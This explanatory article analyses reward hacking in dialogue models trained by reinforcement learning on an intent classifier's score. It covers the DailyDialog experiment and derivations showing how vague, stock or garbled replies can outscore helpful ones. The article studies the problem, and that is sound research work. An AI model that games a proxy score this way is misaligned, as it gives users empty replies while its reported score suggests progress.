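# Reward hacking when a dialogue model is trained on an intent classifier's score

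## Training a dialogue model on a classifier's score

A dialogue model is a language model that replies to people in conversation. Developers usually train it first to predict text from a large collection of writing, then to imitate replies that people wrote, and in many cases they then use reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model produces its own replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. One convenient source of rewards is a classifier, a program (usually a neural network) that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list.

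An intent classifier labels what a reply does in a conversation, such as giving information, asking for it or making a promise. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot when a refund will arrive. "Three to five working days after we receive the parcel" and "Refund times can vary" both give information, so even a perfect classifier assigns them the same label, although only the first helps the customer. Training a model on that label can therefore raise its score while its replies become empty, generic or wrong. Researchers call this kind of outcome reward hacking.

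### The training loop

Each round of training starts from a conversation so far, such as the refund question and whatever came before it. The model samples a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the classifier scores the finished reply. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the next round begins with another conversation. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, set out this scheme for language tasks generally and released a software library for it. The same loop applies to summarisation, translation and chat, with only the scoring function changed.

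The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible reply. Developers also keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. During training, they subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's.

An experiment by Ramamurthy and colleagues helps show why developers want a KL penalty. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews, using a classifier's estimate of how positive the continuation sounded as the reward. The model scored 0.489 before reinforcement learning, 0.602 after training with the penalty, and 0.838 after training without it. But perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is according to another language model, was 33.8 with the penalty and 41.9 without it. The penalty therefore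 keeps the policy closer to ordinary language, but this doesn't guarantee useful replies, because ordinary language includes many vague ones.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of two common algorithms for the update step. PPO alternates between sampling from the policy and updating on the sample. It clips each update, so once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion in the rewarded direction (20% in the setting that did best in the paper's tests), moving it further does not improve the training objective. PPO also trains a value model, a second network that predicts the score, to judge whether a reply did better than expected. Clipping limits the policy's distance from the policy of the previous round, whereas the KL penalty measures its distance from the reference model. Even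 with clipping, a policy can therefore move very far from where it started through many small updates.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO removes the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy itself, and instead samples a group of replies to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this makes the model's replies more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

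*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1. A classifier also gives rewards of this form when a developer uses only its predicted label. If two replies out of eight pass, each passing reply gets a push of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. In the basic version, every token of a reply gets the same push, so the filler in a passing reply gains as much as the words that earned the label. If all eight pass, every score equals the average and the reward gives no push, even if one reply is helpful and the other seven are hollow.

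### Intents and the four labels

Linguists have many inventories of what people do by speaking. The most relevant one here is the set of four intents, or dialogue acts, used in *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017). The dataset contains 13,118 conversations about topics like shopping, holidays and work, collected from websites where learners of English practise. Each conversation has about eight turns, and three experts labelled every utterance with one of the four intents.

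| Intent | What the speaker does | Share of utterances | An everyday reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gives information | 45.2% | "The pharmacy closes at six." |
| Question | Seeks information | 28.6% | "Which branch do you normally use?" |
| Directive | Requests, instructs or suggests; accepts or rejects an offer | 16.8% | "Try the one by the station." |
| Commissive | Accepts or rejects a request or suggestion; makes an offer | 9.4% | "Sure, I'll pick it up on my way home." |

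The boundaries between labels are not always clear. Accepting an offer counts as a directive and accepting a request as a commissive, so "Yes, please" to a cup of coffee is a directive, while "Yes, of course" to a plea for help is a commissive. The label therefore depends on the previous turn. One utterance can also do two things at once ("Sure, I'll bring it. What time?"). *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) acknowledges that this happens in speech generally but, like the dataset, uses one label per utterance.

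Li and colleagues report 78.9% agreement among their experts, who settled disagreements by majority or by labelling again. Some of the final labels are odd. *Conversational Analysis of Daily Dialog Data using Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts* (2022) lists "That's right." as a question and "Mike, you're late again." as a commissive. It also lists "Ok." as a commissive, which is reasonable but means that a two-letter reply can be enough to receive a label.

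An intent-match reward is high when a classifier assigns the model's reply the target intent, which is the intent the reply should have. The target is usually the intent of what a person said at the same point in a recorded conversation. The pass rate is the share of replies that receive the target intent.

### Three uses of the word "intent"

In work on chatbots, "intent" also commonly means what the user wants. A developer who rewards a booking assistant when the user gets a table at eight o'clock is scoring whether the user's goal was met. That reward has other weaknesses, but the model cannot earn it with a vague reply unless the table is booked. An intent-match reward scores the intent of the model's own reply, so "I can help you with that" counts as an offer whether or not any help follows.

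A developer may also train a model to label intents. *InterroLang* (2023) reports a model of this type, trained on a thousand DailyDialog conversations, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false labels) of 68.7% on unseen ones. If a developer trained that model by reinforcement learning and rewarded correct labels, a higher score on new, well-labelled conversations would mean the model was better at its task. It could not learn to give useless replies, because it writes no replies. When the same classifier scores another model's replies, its label becomes a proxy for how useful a reply is, which it was not built to measure. Its labelling errors also affect the reward, and an F1 of 68.7% is modest for a classifier that will score every reply in a training run.

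Intents can also enter reinforcement learning as the actions a policy chooses. In *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, Xu, Wu and Wu (2018) trained a policy to pick the next dialogue act, such as staying on the topic or switching it with a question, while a separate network with fixed parameters wrote the sentence. Their reward combined the expected length of the conversation with the relevance of the replies. Unlike an intent-match reward, it did not score whether the policy chose the right act.

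### Why score with a classifier

The appeal of training on a classifier's score is mostly practical. Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scores. *DeepSeekMath* describes a run with around 144,000 questions and 64 sampled answers to each, so one full pass produces more than nine million answers. Nobody can hire people to mark that many as they appear, and Ramamurthy and colleagues call human feedback on every sample prohibitive. A classifier marks a reply in a fraction of a second for almost no money. If its parameters are fixed, it also gives the same text the same score every time, so developers can compare training runs more easily than they could with a changing group of human raters.

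Some evidence suggests that the approach can also use data efficiently. In the film-review task, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that using a classifier trained on labelled reviews as the reward produced better results than imitation training with five times as much data. That comparison dates from 2022 and measured success with a sentiment classifier, so it is weak evidence about dialogue, for which their experiments included a learned intent classifier on DailyDialog. Their argument that labelling a text is probably easier than writing a good one has held up better.

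The two main alternatives to a classifier are a preference reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which one people would favour, and an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade replies, usually against a written rubric. Unlike a classifier, both aim to measure overall quality, but imperfectly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces the failures of preference models to surface features that used to win approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, and those of LLM judges to the judging model's blind spots. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge's verdict also depends on how it interprets its rubric.

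The survey's third category is the programmatic verifier, such as a unit test for code or a checker for mathematical answers, which is reliable within a narrow scope. An intent classifier falls between these categories because its scope is as narrow as a verifier's, covering only the type of reply, but it makes the same kinds of errors as other learned models.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and the proxy gap

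The general problem is much older than language models. The economist Charles Goodhart observed it in 1975, and Goodhart's law is usually quoted in a later paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a case from university admissions. Ratings reward selectivity, and some universities have turned away their most qualified applicants to look more selective, so their rejection rates stopped being informative.

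In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not promote, or that reduce, what the reward was meant to promote. Formal definitions vary in strictness. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and the true aim "hackable" if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true aim ranks the other. Intent match, as the proxy, and usefulness, as the true aim, easily meet this condition. Where the human reference was a statement, the reward is higher for a policy that always gives an empty statement than for one that asks the clarifying question the customer needed, though the customer would prefer the question.

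"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value. Hackability means that optimizing one reward could lower the other, so experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in a particular training run.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) sought a definition of reward hacking closer to practice. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy, so that it was a sensible choice to begin with. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. For a dialogue model, the natural base policy is the reference model. By this definition, a model is not reward hacking if its pass rate rises while its usefulness stays the same.

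Wahi also counts that case and gives an example from a production system. A revised prompt raised the pass rate that an LLM judge gave to a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely because the explanations used more of the vocabulary the judge favoured. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change. Although the example involved no reinforcement learning, the wider definition seems better for dialogue, because a developer who reads a higher score as progress is mistaken whether usefulness fell or stayed the same.

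Wahi writes the proxy gap as g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π), where π is the policy, Ĵ(π) its average proxy reward and J(π) its average true reward. For a dialogue model, the true reward is usefulness, meaning how well a reply serves the person in that conversation, as judged by people or by a measure that training did not use. If 90% of replies pass and readers find 55% useful, the gap is 35 percentage points. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their gap would be negative.) Both rewards must be on a common scale for the subtraction to be meaningful. A gap alone does not prove hacking. A reward that overstates the usefulness of every reply by the same amount still ranks all replies correctly, so training on it does no harm. Training can do harm when the reward's errors favour some replies over others.

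DailyDialog (Li et al., 2017) reports a mild version of this problem in a system that didn't use reinforcement learning. The system picked replies from a stock of existing ones, and Li and colleagues changed its ranking to prefer candidates from conversations with a similar sequence of intents. The share of chosen replies whose intent matched the human reply's rose from 46.3% to 47.3%, but word overlap with the human reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.258 to 0.204. The result proves little, because the gain in matching is tiny and word overlap is a crude measure of quality. Still, Li and colleagues rightly cautioned that it was "unsafe to conclude" from their intent figures that a higher match means a better reply.

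## How an intent-match reward is built and what it leaves unchecked

In the 2017 DailyDialog experiment, the system only chose among existing replies, so no model could learn to exploit the intent score. Ramamurthy and colleagues later used the same dataset to train a model by reinforcement learning, with intent match as most of the reward. The task is part of GRUE, their benchmark of seven language tasks, each with automatic measures that a model can optimise. The dialogue task is a good worked example because the reward is simple and people also rated the resulting replies.

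### Building the reward

In this experiment, Ramamurthy and colleagues gave the policy, GPT-2, up to five turns of a conversation and had it write the next one. Splitting the conversations this way produced about 35,000 examples for training, 3,000 for choosing settings and 3,000 for testing. In each example, the turn a person wrote next serves as the reference reply and supplies the target intent.

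They also needed a classifier. They took RoBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text, and trained it further on DailyDialog until it could sort an utterance into the dataset's intents. With that in place, each reply went through the following steps:

1. The policy samples a reply of at most 50 tokens, drawing each token from the 20 most probable ones.
2. The classifier labels the reply. The intent match is 1 if the label equals the target intent and 0 otherwise.
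3. METEOR, a measure from machine translation, compares the words of the reply with those of the reference reply and gives a score from 0 to 1. Synonyms and different forms of a word count as matches, and the score falls when the shared words come in a different order.
4. The reward is a weighted sum of the two: 0.75 × intent match + 0.25 × METEOR.
5. The training program subtracts the KL penalty, and PPO updates the policy.

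Step 2 uses a hard score, which depends only on the predicted label. A soft score would use the classifier's probability for the target label, so a reply with a 90% probability of being a directive would score 0.9 instead of 1.

The weights ensure that every reply that passes the intent check scores higher than every reply that fails. A passing reply scores at least 0.75 even if it shares no words with the reference, while a failing reply scores at most 0.25 even if it repeats the reference exactly. METEOR affects only the ranking within each group. Ramamurthy and colleagues chose the weights by looking at word-overlap scores and intent accuracy on validation examples. The reward is built from the same kinds of measures, so this choice added no outside evidence about which replies people find useful.

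### What the classifier reads

A classifier might take only the reply as input, or the previous turn as well, which affects which mistakes it can detect. Ramamurthy and colleagues write only that theirs classifies "given text". According to the documentation for *RL4LMs*, the AllenAI library released with the paper, a reward function receives the prompt, the model's reply and the reference reply. It could pass any of these to the classifier, so a developer who reuses the task should check the reward's code before training.

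A classifier given only the reply cannot distinguish a "yes" that is a directive from one that is a commissive. It also gives an instruction the same label in every conversation, even where the instruction is off topic. Adding the previous turn would help with the first problem but probably less with the second, because the classifier was trained on real conversations, where almost every reply is relevant. None of DailyDialog's four labels means "off topic" or "nonsense", so even a meaningless string of words receives one of them.

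Ramamurthy and colleagues also don't report the classifier's accuracy in their account of the dialogue task. The account rajkumarrrk uploaded the classifier to the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *roberta-daily-dialog-intent-classifier*, with a 28-byte description file that is too short to document its accuracy or expected input. The missing information matters beyond one experiment because other developers can easily reuse the classifier. OpenRL, another reinforcement learning library, has a DailyDialog example that uses it in a reward with the same two parts and a KL term.

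### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone writes, "My card was charged twice. What should I do?" The reference reply is "Call your bank and ask them to cancel the second payment", so the target intent is directive. The table gives four invented replies with assumed METEOR scores. The scores are realistic in size, since the models in the experiment averaged between 0.19 and 0.22.

| | Reply | Classifier's label | METEOR | Reward |
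|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Ring the bank today and dispute the second charge." | Directive | 0.30 | 0.825 |
| B | "You should do something about that." | Directive | 0.10 | 0.775 |
| C | "Is one of the two payments still marked as pending?" | Question | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| D | "Bank the call should twice payment do." | Directive | 0.12 | 0.78 |

Reply A tells the customer what to do and reply B gives no help, but B earns 94% of A's reward. The garbled reply D scores slightly higher than B because it contains a few of the right words. Reply C earns almost nothing, although it could be the most helpful of the four, because a pending payment may disappear without any action and the customer would then have no reason to call the bank.

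GRPO updates the model according to how the rewards within a group differ. Suppose these four replies formed a group, with an average reward of about 0.60. Their advantages, which set how strongly the update makes each reply more or less likely, would be +0.67 for A, +0.52 for B, −1.73 for C and +0.54 for D. The update would encourage the empty and garbled replies almost as strongly as the good advice. Its strongest effect by far would be to make the clarifying question less likely.

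A soft score could make the ranking worse. "You should" is a typical way to begin a directive, so the classifier might give B a probability of 0.98 and the more unusual wording of A only 0.80. B, the empty reply, would then earn a higher reward than A (0.76 against 0.675) because its form is easier to recognise, even though both are directives.

### What the reward leaves unchecked

Intent match does not measure whether a reply is relevant. "Try the one by the station" is a directive, so it would score at least 0.75 as an answer to the customer who was charged twice. METEOR offers some protection, because an off-topic reply usually shares few words with the reference. But METEOR can add at most 0.25, and in practice even good replies get only a small part of that. The difference in usefulness between A and B changes the reward by only 0.05.

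Whether the advice is correct affects the reward even less. Changing one word of the reference reply turns it into "Call your bank and ask them to repeat the second payment", which is bad advice. It is still a directive, and ten of its eleven words match, so the reward falls by only about 0.02. A correct reply in different words can lower the reward much more. "Contact the shop and have them refund the duplicate" may be just as good as calling the bank, but it shares few words with the reference.

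The intent match also ignores how specific a reply is. The label "directive" covers every instruction from "do something" to a full list of steps, and the intent match is 1 for all of them. METEOR rewards specific details only if they match those in the reference. If they differ, the extra words can lower the score, since METEOR also penalizes unmatched words in the reply. Vague advice is therefore safer than detailed advice that follows a different but equally good plan.

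The reward also treats one person's choice of intent as the only correct one. Suppose that in one kind of conversation, people give advice 60% of the time and ask a question 40% of the time, and the policy can't predict which. A policy that always gives advice matches the target 60% of the time, while one that copies the human mixture matches only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training for intent match therefore favours the most common intent in each kind of situation, and less common ones disappear even when they would often have been good choices.

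### Under-specified labels and classifier errors

Replies B and D receive too much reward for different reasons. The classifier correctly labels B a directive, but B is useless. It is rewarded anyway because the label is under-specified, meaning that it leaves out the qualities that would make the reply helpful. D's excess reward comes from a classifier error if the classifier labels it an instruction and a careful reader would not.

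The two causes need different fixes. More training data or a larger model might teach the classifier not to label D a directive, if the developer also added a label for nonsense. Neither more data nor a larger model would change the reward for B, so the developer has to measure something besides intent or use labels that distinguish helpful instructions from empty ones.

Classifier errors also penalise good replies. If the classifier mistakes the reference reply for a statement, an exact copy of it earns 0.25, while "You should do something about that" earns 0.775. If the classifier labels 80% of human replies correctly, exact copies of those replies would earn about 0.85 on average. A policy could earn more by copying the content less faithfully and using phrases that the classifier recognises more reliably.

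Reply C is a separate case. The classifier labels it correctly, and the label describes it well enough, but the target allows only one intent, so a better classifier would fail the reply just as consistently.

### What happened when the model trained on this reward

Ramamurthy and colleagues compared six models on DailyDialog. One was GPT-2 without further training, and another was trained to imitate the human replies. The other four were trained with reinforcement learning, each starting from one of these two models. Two used PPO and two used NLPO (natural language policy optimisation), their variant of PPO that limits each choice to tokens to which a recent copy of the policy assigns high probability.

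The human evaluation used 100 randomly chosen replies from each model. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each reply on a five-point scale, which gave 300 ratings per model.

| Model | Intent match | METEOR | Coherence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 42.7% | 0.191 | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| GPT-2, then PPO | 47.4% | 0.221 | 4.18 | 3.32 |
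| GPT-2, then NLPO | 49.0% | 0.221 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Imitation | 43.7% | 0.186 | 3.96 | 3.59 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 45.5% | 0.198 | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Imitation, then NLPO | 45.4% | 0.205 | 4.13 | 3.58 |

The comparison between PPO and imitation seems to show a gap between intent match, the proxy, and the quality of the replies. PPO's replies matched the target intent more often than imitation's and scored higher on coherence (4.18 against 3.96), but people rated their quality lower (3.32 against 3.59). NLPO's replies matched the intent most often of all, and they also scored below imitation's on quality.

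In their general description of the human studies, Ramamurthy and colleagues define one rating, quality, as how correct or appropriate a reply is in its context, and the other, fluency, as how well written it is. The DailyDialog rating form also has a question headed "Fluency/Grammaticality". The coherence column therefore probably records fluency, which would make quality the closer measure of usefulness. If so, PPO's replies were better written than the imitation model's but suited the conversation less well.

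This PPO run started from GPT-2 without further training, not from the imitation model. Compared with that starting model, quality rose from 3.20 to 3.32 while intent match rose by 4.7 percentage points. The rise in quality was not statistically significant (p = 0.82, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05). There is no sign that training on the reward made GPT-2's replies worse, so this run does not meet the stricter definition of reward hacking, which requires quality to fall below that of the starting model. Quality may have been lower than the imitation model's because GPT-2 learned more from examples of human replies than from the reward.

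The runs that started from the imitation model are a better test of whether the reward adds anything useful. PPO raised intent match from 43.7% to 45.5%, while quality fell from 3.59 to 3.48. NLPO raised intent match by a similar amount and left quality almost unchanged at 3.58. Neither change in quality was statistically significant. This fits the wider definition of reward hacking, in which the score improves and usefulness does not, but the gains in intent match were under two points, and a similarly small effect on usefulness could easily go unnoticed in 300 ratings.

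### How much the automatic scores mean

The intent figures are less impressive next to a simple baseline. A policy that always gave information would match the target about 45% of the time, assuming the test examples have the same mix of intents as the whole dataset and the classifier makes no errors. GPT-2 and the imitation model both score below this, and PPO scores only about two percentage points above it.

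The PPO model might have learned to judge which intent suits a conversation, or it might have learned to make more statements. The reported results can't distinguish these explanations because they give one overall intent accuracy for each model, with no breakdown by intent. There is also no estimate of how often two people replying to the same conversation would choose the same intent. Without one, we can't tell how close 49% is to the best a good conversational partner could achieve.

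METEOR was part of the reward, and it rose from 0.191 to 0.221 with PPO. But when the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are applied to the test results, the average reward rises from about 0.37 to 0.41, and more than four fifths of that increase comes from intent match. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of a reply with the reference, barely changed, from 0.854 to 0.861. It was the only one of the benchmark's three listed measures for the task that the reward did not include.

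The paper also reports several measures of variety, which could reveal a drift towards generic replies. The proportion of distinct words in short stretches of text fell from 0.608 to 0.581 with PPO and to 0.568 with NLPO, but the proportion over the whole set of replies rose slightly. Average length hardly changed, so the policy did not raise its reward by writing much shorter or longer replies.

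### What the sample replies look like

The paper shows replies to three randomly picked conversations. In one, a shop assistant recommends a radio and lists its features, including an AM/FM band. In the dataset, the customer then asks the price. The PPO model instead replied, "You said AM / FM. Are you sure about that?" This is also a question, so it should earn the full intent reward, but it only queries what the assistant just said. In another conversation, someone suggests lamb kebabs, and the PPO model replied, "well you might want to take a peek." This sounds like a suggestion but doesn't answer the offer.

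These replies illustrate an under-specified label well, but they don't show that reinforcement learning caused the problem. Before any further training, GPT-2 gave an equally unhelpful reply about the radio, asking whether the customer lacked the AM/FM band. The version trained by imitation and then NLPO asked what was wrong with a radio that the assistant had just called very reliable. GPT-2 is a small, old model that often loses track of a conversation whatever the reward.

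### How far to trust the ratings

The raters did not agree much with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.25 across the six models and two ratings. Low agreement makes each rating noisy, although an average of 300 ratings can still be informative. Agreement can also be low when the replies are similar in quality, because raters then have few clear differences to agree on. In the benchmark's task of describing a table in words, agreement on the fluency of the untrained model's output reached 0.72, probably because that output was obviously broken.

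The significance tests have a more serious problem. Ramamurthy and colleagues used Tukey's test, which compares every pair of models and adjusts for the number of comparisons. All six models had the same number of ratings, so pairs with nearly equal differences should have nearly equal p-values. But in the quality ratings, a difference of 0.107 has a p-value of 0.009 and a difference of 0.110 has one of 0.896, so at least one of these p-values must be wrong.

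The comparison between PPO and imitation has no visible error of this kind. Its p-values are 0.010 for quality and 0.049 for coherence, the latter only just below the usual threshold. Errors elsewhere in the same table are a reason to treat both with caution. The standard form of the test also assumes independent ratings, but each reply was rated three times, and only about 30 people rated each model. This probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

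### Whether the task is easy to hack

Ramamurthy and colleagues classify the dialogue task as not easily reward hackable. They also report that reinforcement learning beat imitation on it in both automatic and human evaluation. The human ratings support this for coherence but not for quality, and averaging the two gives imitation a very slight lead over both PPO and NLPO. They also classify the table-description task inconsistently, describing it as more prone to reward hacking in the text but marking it as not easily hackable in the summary table.

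There is a reasonable case that nothing dramatic happened here, partly because of the training set-up. The run lasted 128,000 steps. If each step is one token, as in the paper's general formulation, the policy produced only about 7,000 replies of average length, far fewer than the number of training examples. The KL penalty also began with a coefficient of 0.2, compared with 0.001 in the benchmark's translation and question-answering tasks. At 0.2, making a reply ten times as likely as it was under the reference model lowers the reward by about 0.46, more than half of the 0.75 that a reply gains by passing. Training then adjusted the coefficient automatically to keep the policy near a set distance from the reference model.

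A short run under a strong penalty is weak evidence of how the same reward would affect a longer run or one with a weaker penalty. The film-review score jumped without the penalty, which is a reason not to assume that the result would carry over. In two of the five tasks with human ratings, people preferred imitation alone to imitation followed by PPO, contrary to the automatic measures. The researchers suggested that this could be reward hacking that the automatic measures had missed.

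## How optimisation favours useless replies that pass

For any reward with a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best possible policy, which is where training would end if it worked perfectly. This formula can help predict the effect of training longer on an intent-match reward, or with a weaker penalty. It gives a useless reply the same boost as a useful one with the same score.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

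Let π0(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives reply y in conversation x, and π(y|x) the policy's probability for the same reply. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π0),

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π‖π0) is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over the policy's own replies. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on replies that the reference model rarely gives.

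The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z,

where r(x,y) is the reply's reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives in a few lines, rewrites the objective as β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The policy has no influence on the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the objective is highest when π equals π*, and no other policy does as well.

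*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this kind of training as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the evidence concerns only intent, the update can improve usefulness only where usefulness correlates with intent.

Comparing two replies, a and b, to the same conversation removes Z from the formula:

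π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = π0(a|x) / π0(b|x) × exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β).

Perfect training therefore changes the odds between two replies only through the difference in their scores, and a smaller β magnifies that difference.

### A hard score raises the pass rate but keeps the mix

Suppose the reference model's replies pass the intent check 40% of the time. Half of the passing replies and 30% of the failing ones are useful, so average usefulness is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and β is 0.2.

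The formula multiplies the weight of every passing reply by exp(1/0.2), or about 148.4, and leaves the weight of failing replies unchanged. Passing replies then have a total weight of 0.4 × 148.4 = 59.4, against 0.6 for the rest, so the pass rate rises to 99%. But the formula multiplies useful and useless passing replies by the same factor, so half of the passing replies are still useless. Average usefulness rises only to 0.50, and the proxy gap widens from 2 percentage points to 49.

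A weaker penalty would not help, because average usefulness cannot rise above 0.5, the average for passing replies before training. As β approaches zero, the best policy becomes the reference model restricted to replies that pass. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, derive the same distribution by finding, among models that produce only passing texts, the one closest to the reference model. A developer who knows the target intent could get the same replies without training by sampling from the reference model until a reply passes. With a pass rate of 40%, this takes 2.5 attempts on average.

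Usefulness rose in this example because passing replies were more often useful than failing ones. It can fall when the failing replies include many good clarifying questions. If 60% of the failing replies were useful, the same training would lower average usefulness from 0.56 to 0.50.

The example also assumes that the policy's input identifies the target intent. In the DailyDialog task, the input is only the conversation, so the relevant reward is an average over the intents that people might have chosen. In the earlier case, people give advice 60% of the time and ask a question 40% of the time, so the average reward is 0.6 for advice and 0.4 for a question. If the reference model copies the human mixture, the best policy gives advice 80% of the time at β = 0.2 and almost always at β = 0.02. The pass rate rises from 52% to 56% at β = 0.2 and to 60% at β = 0.02, so a small gain in the pass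 rate can come with a large loss of variety.

### A soft score favours stock phrases

When the reward is the classifier's probability, replies that pass can still earn different rewards. Suppose all the reference model's replies have the right intent, but half are useful and score 0.80, while the other half are stock phrases and score 0.99. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, optimisation multiplies the odds of a stock phrase by exp(0.19/0.2), or about 2.6, which raises the share of stock phrases from 50% to 72%. At β = 0.02, the factor is about 13,000 and their share exceeds 99.9%. The average reward rises from 0.895 to 0.99, which looks like progress, but the useful replies have almost disappeared.

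Stock phrases can come to dominate even if they are rare at the start. If they make up 1% of the reference model's replies, they reach only 2.5% at β = 0.2 but 99% at β = 0.02.

The effect also depends on the scale of the score. Some classifiers can return a logit, the logarithm of the odds, instead of a probability. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to a logit of 1.4 and one of 0.99 to a logit of 4.6, so the gap between the two kinds of reply grows from 0.19 to 3.2. If a developer used logits as the reward, stock phrases would replace almost all other replies, even at β = 0.2.

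A hard score avoids this particular problem because the useful and stock replies both score 1 and keep their equal shares at any β. It also discards the classifier's confidence, which does no harm in this example.

### Why stereotyped wording scores highest

The gap between 0.80 and 0.99 is invented, but we have good reason to expect gaps in that direction. A classifier learns how often each kind of wording goes with each label. If "why don't you" appears in 200 training examples and 198 of them are directives, a well-fitted classifier gives the phrase a probability near 0.99 of being a directive. A more unusual piece of advice might resemble only five examples, four of them directives, and so get about 0.80. The higher score reflects how typical the wording is of its label, and typical wording often suits many situations.

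Specific replies also tend to express more than one intent. "The branch on Mill Street is open until six, so take the card there" gives information and advice, so the classifier divides its probability between the two labels. "You should do something about it" suggests only the directive label. Adding helpful detail can therefore lower the soft score even if the predicted label stays the same.

During training, the policy may also begin to write text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a learned reward is reliable only near the examples it was fitted to, which cover a tiny fraction of possible conversations and replies. Errors elsewhere enter the formula through exp(r/β), so a modest overestimate can change a reply's probability a lot. The paper analyses models of human preferences, but an intent classifier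 also generalises from limited data.

These tendencies will not hold for every classifier. One that gives almost every clear directive a probability above 0.99 leaves little to exploit. If stock phrases score 0.999 and the alternatives score 0.990, stock phrases that start at 50% of replies would reach only 61% at β = 0.02.

### What GRPO does with the same scores

If six of the eight replies in a GRPO group pass a hard score, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each passing reply then gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failing reply −1.73. If three of the six passing replies are empty, training encourages them as much as the three good ones. If a useful clarifying question fails, training discourages it three times as strongly as it encourages each passing reply.

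When all eight replies pass, every advantage is zero, so the hard score provides no training signal just when the developer would most want to separate good replies from useless ones.

A soft score still provides a training signal at this stage, but the signal may favour the wrong replies. If four useful replies score 0.80 and four stock phrases score 0.99, their advantages are −1 and +1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 0.985 and 0.990 would give the same advantages, and training would favour the stock phrases just as strongly despite the trivial difference in the classifier's confidence.

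This division also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, because in GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, the penalty is a separate term that is not divided. With scores of 0.80 and 0.99 in equal numbers, the standard deviation is 0.095. Dividing the rewards by 0.095 has the same effect as multiplying β by 0.095, so a β of 0.2 initially acts like one of about 0.02 on the original scores. By the formula above, this raises the share of stock phrases from 72% of replies to nearly all of them.

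### Why real training can collapse onto one phrase

Without a KL penalty, training on a hard score does nothing to keep replies varied. A policy that answers every request for advice with the same vague directive earns the same full reward as one that gives a different, well-chosen directive each time. Korbak and Perez argue that maximising reward alone inevitably leads to what they call distribution collapse, in which a language model loses its range of outputs.

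With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among equally scored replies. But training approaches that policy through many small updates based on samples, and common replies appear in more samples. Suppose, in a simplified model where each reply has its own adjustable parameter, that two passing replies have equal scores and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. An ordinary gradient step raises the first reply's parameter three times as much as the second's, so the first becomes even more likely relative to the second. The KL penalty counteracts this, but training may stop before it has restored the original ratio.

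A language model also uses the same parameters in every conversation. A phrase like "I can help you with that" may pass in thousands of conversations, and each success makes it more likely in the others. A specific answer about one customer's refund probably has much less effect elsewhere, so stock phrases have an advantage that the formula leaves out.

When the penalty is weak, a policy also loses little value by collapsing to a single reply. Under the rewritten objective, a policy's value is β × KL(π‖π*) below the best possible. Suppose a phrase makes up 1% of the best policy's replies to some message. A policy that always gives that phrase loses β × ln 100. This is 0.92 at β = 0.2, nearly the whole reward for passing, but only 0.09 at β = 0.02.

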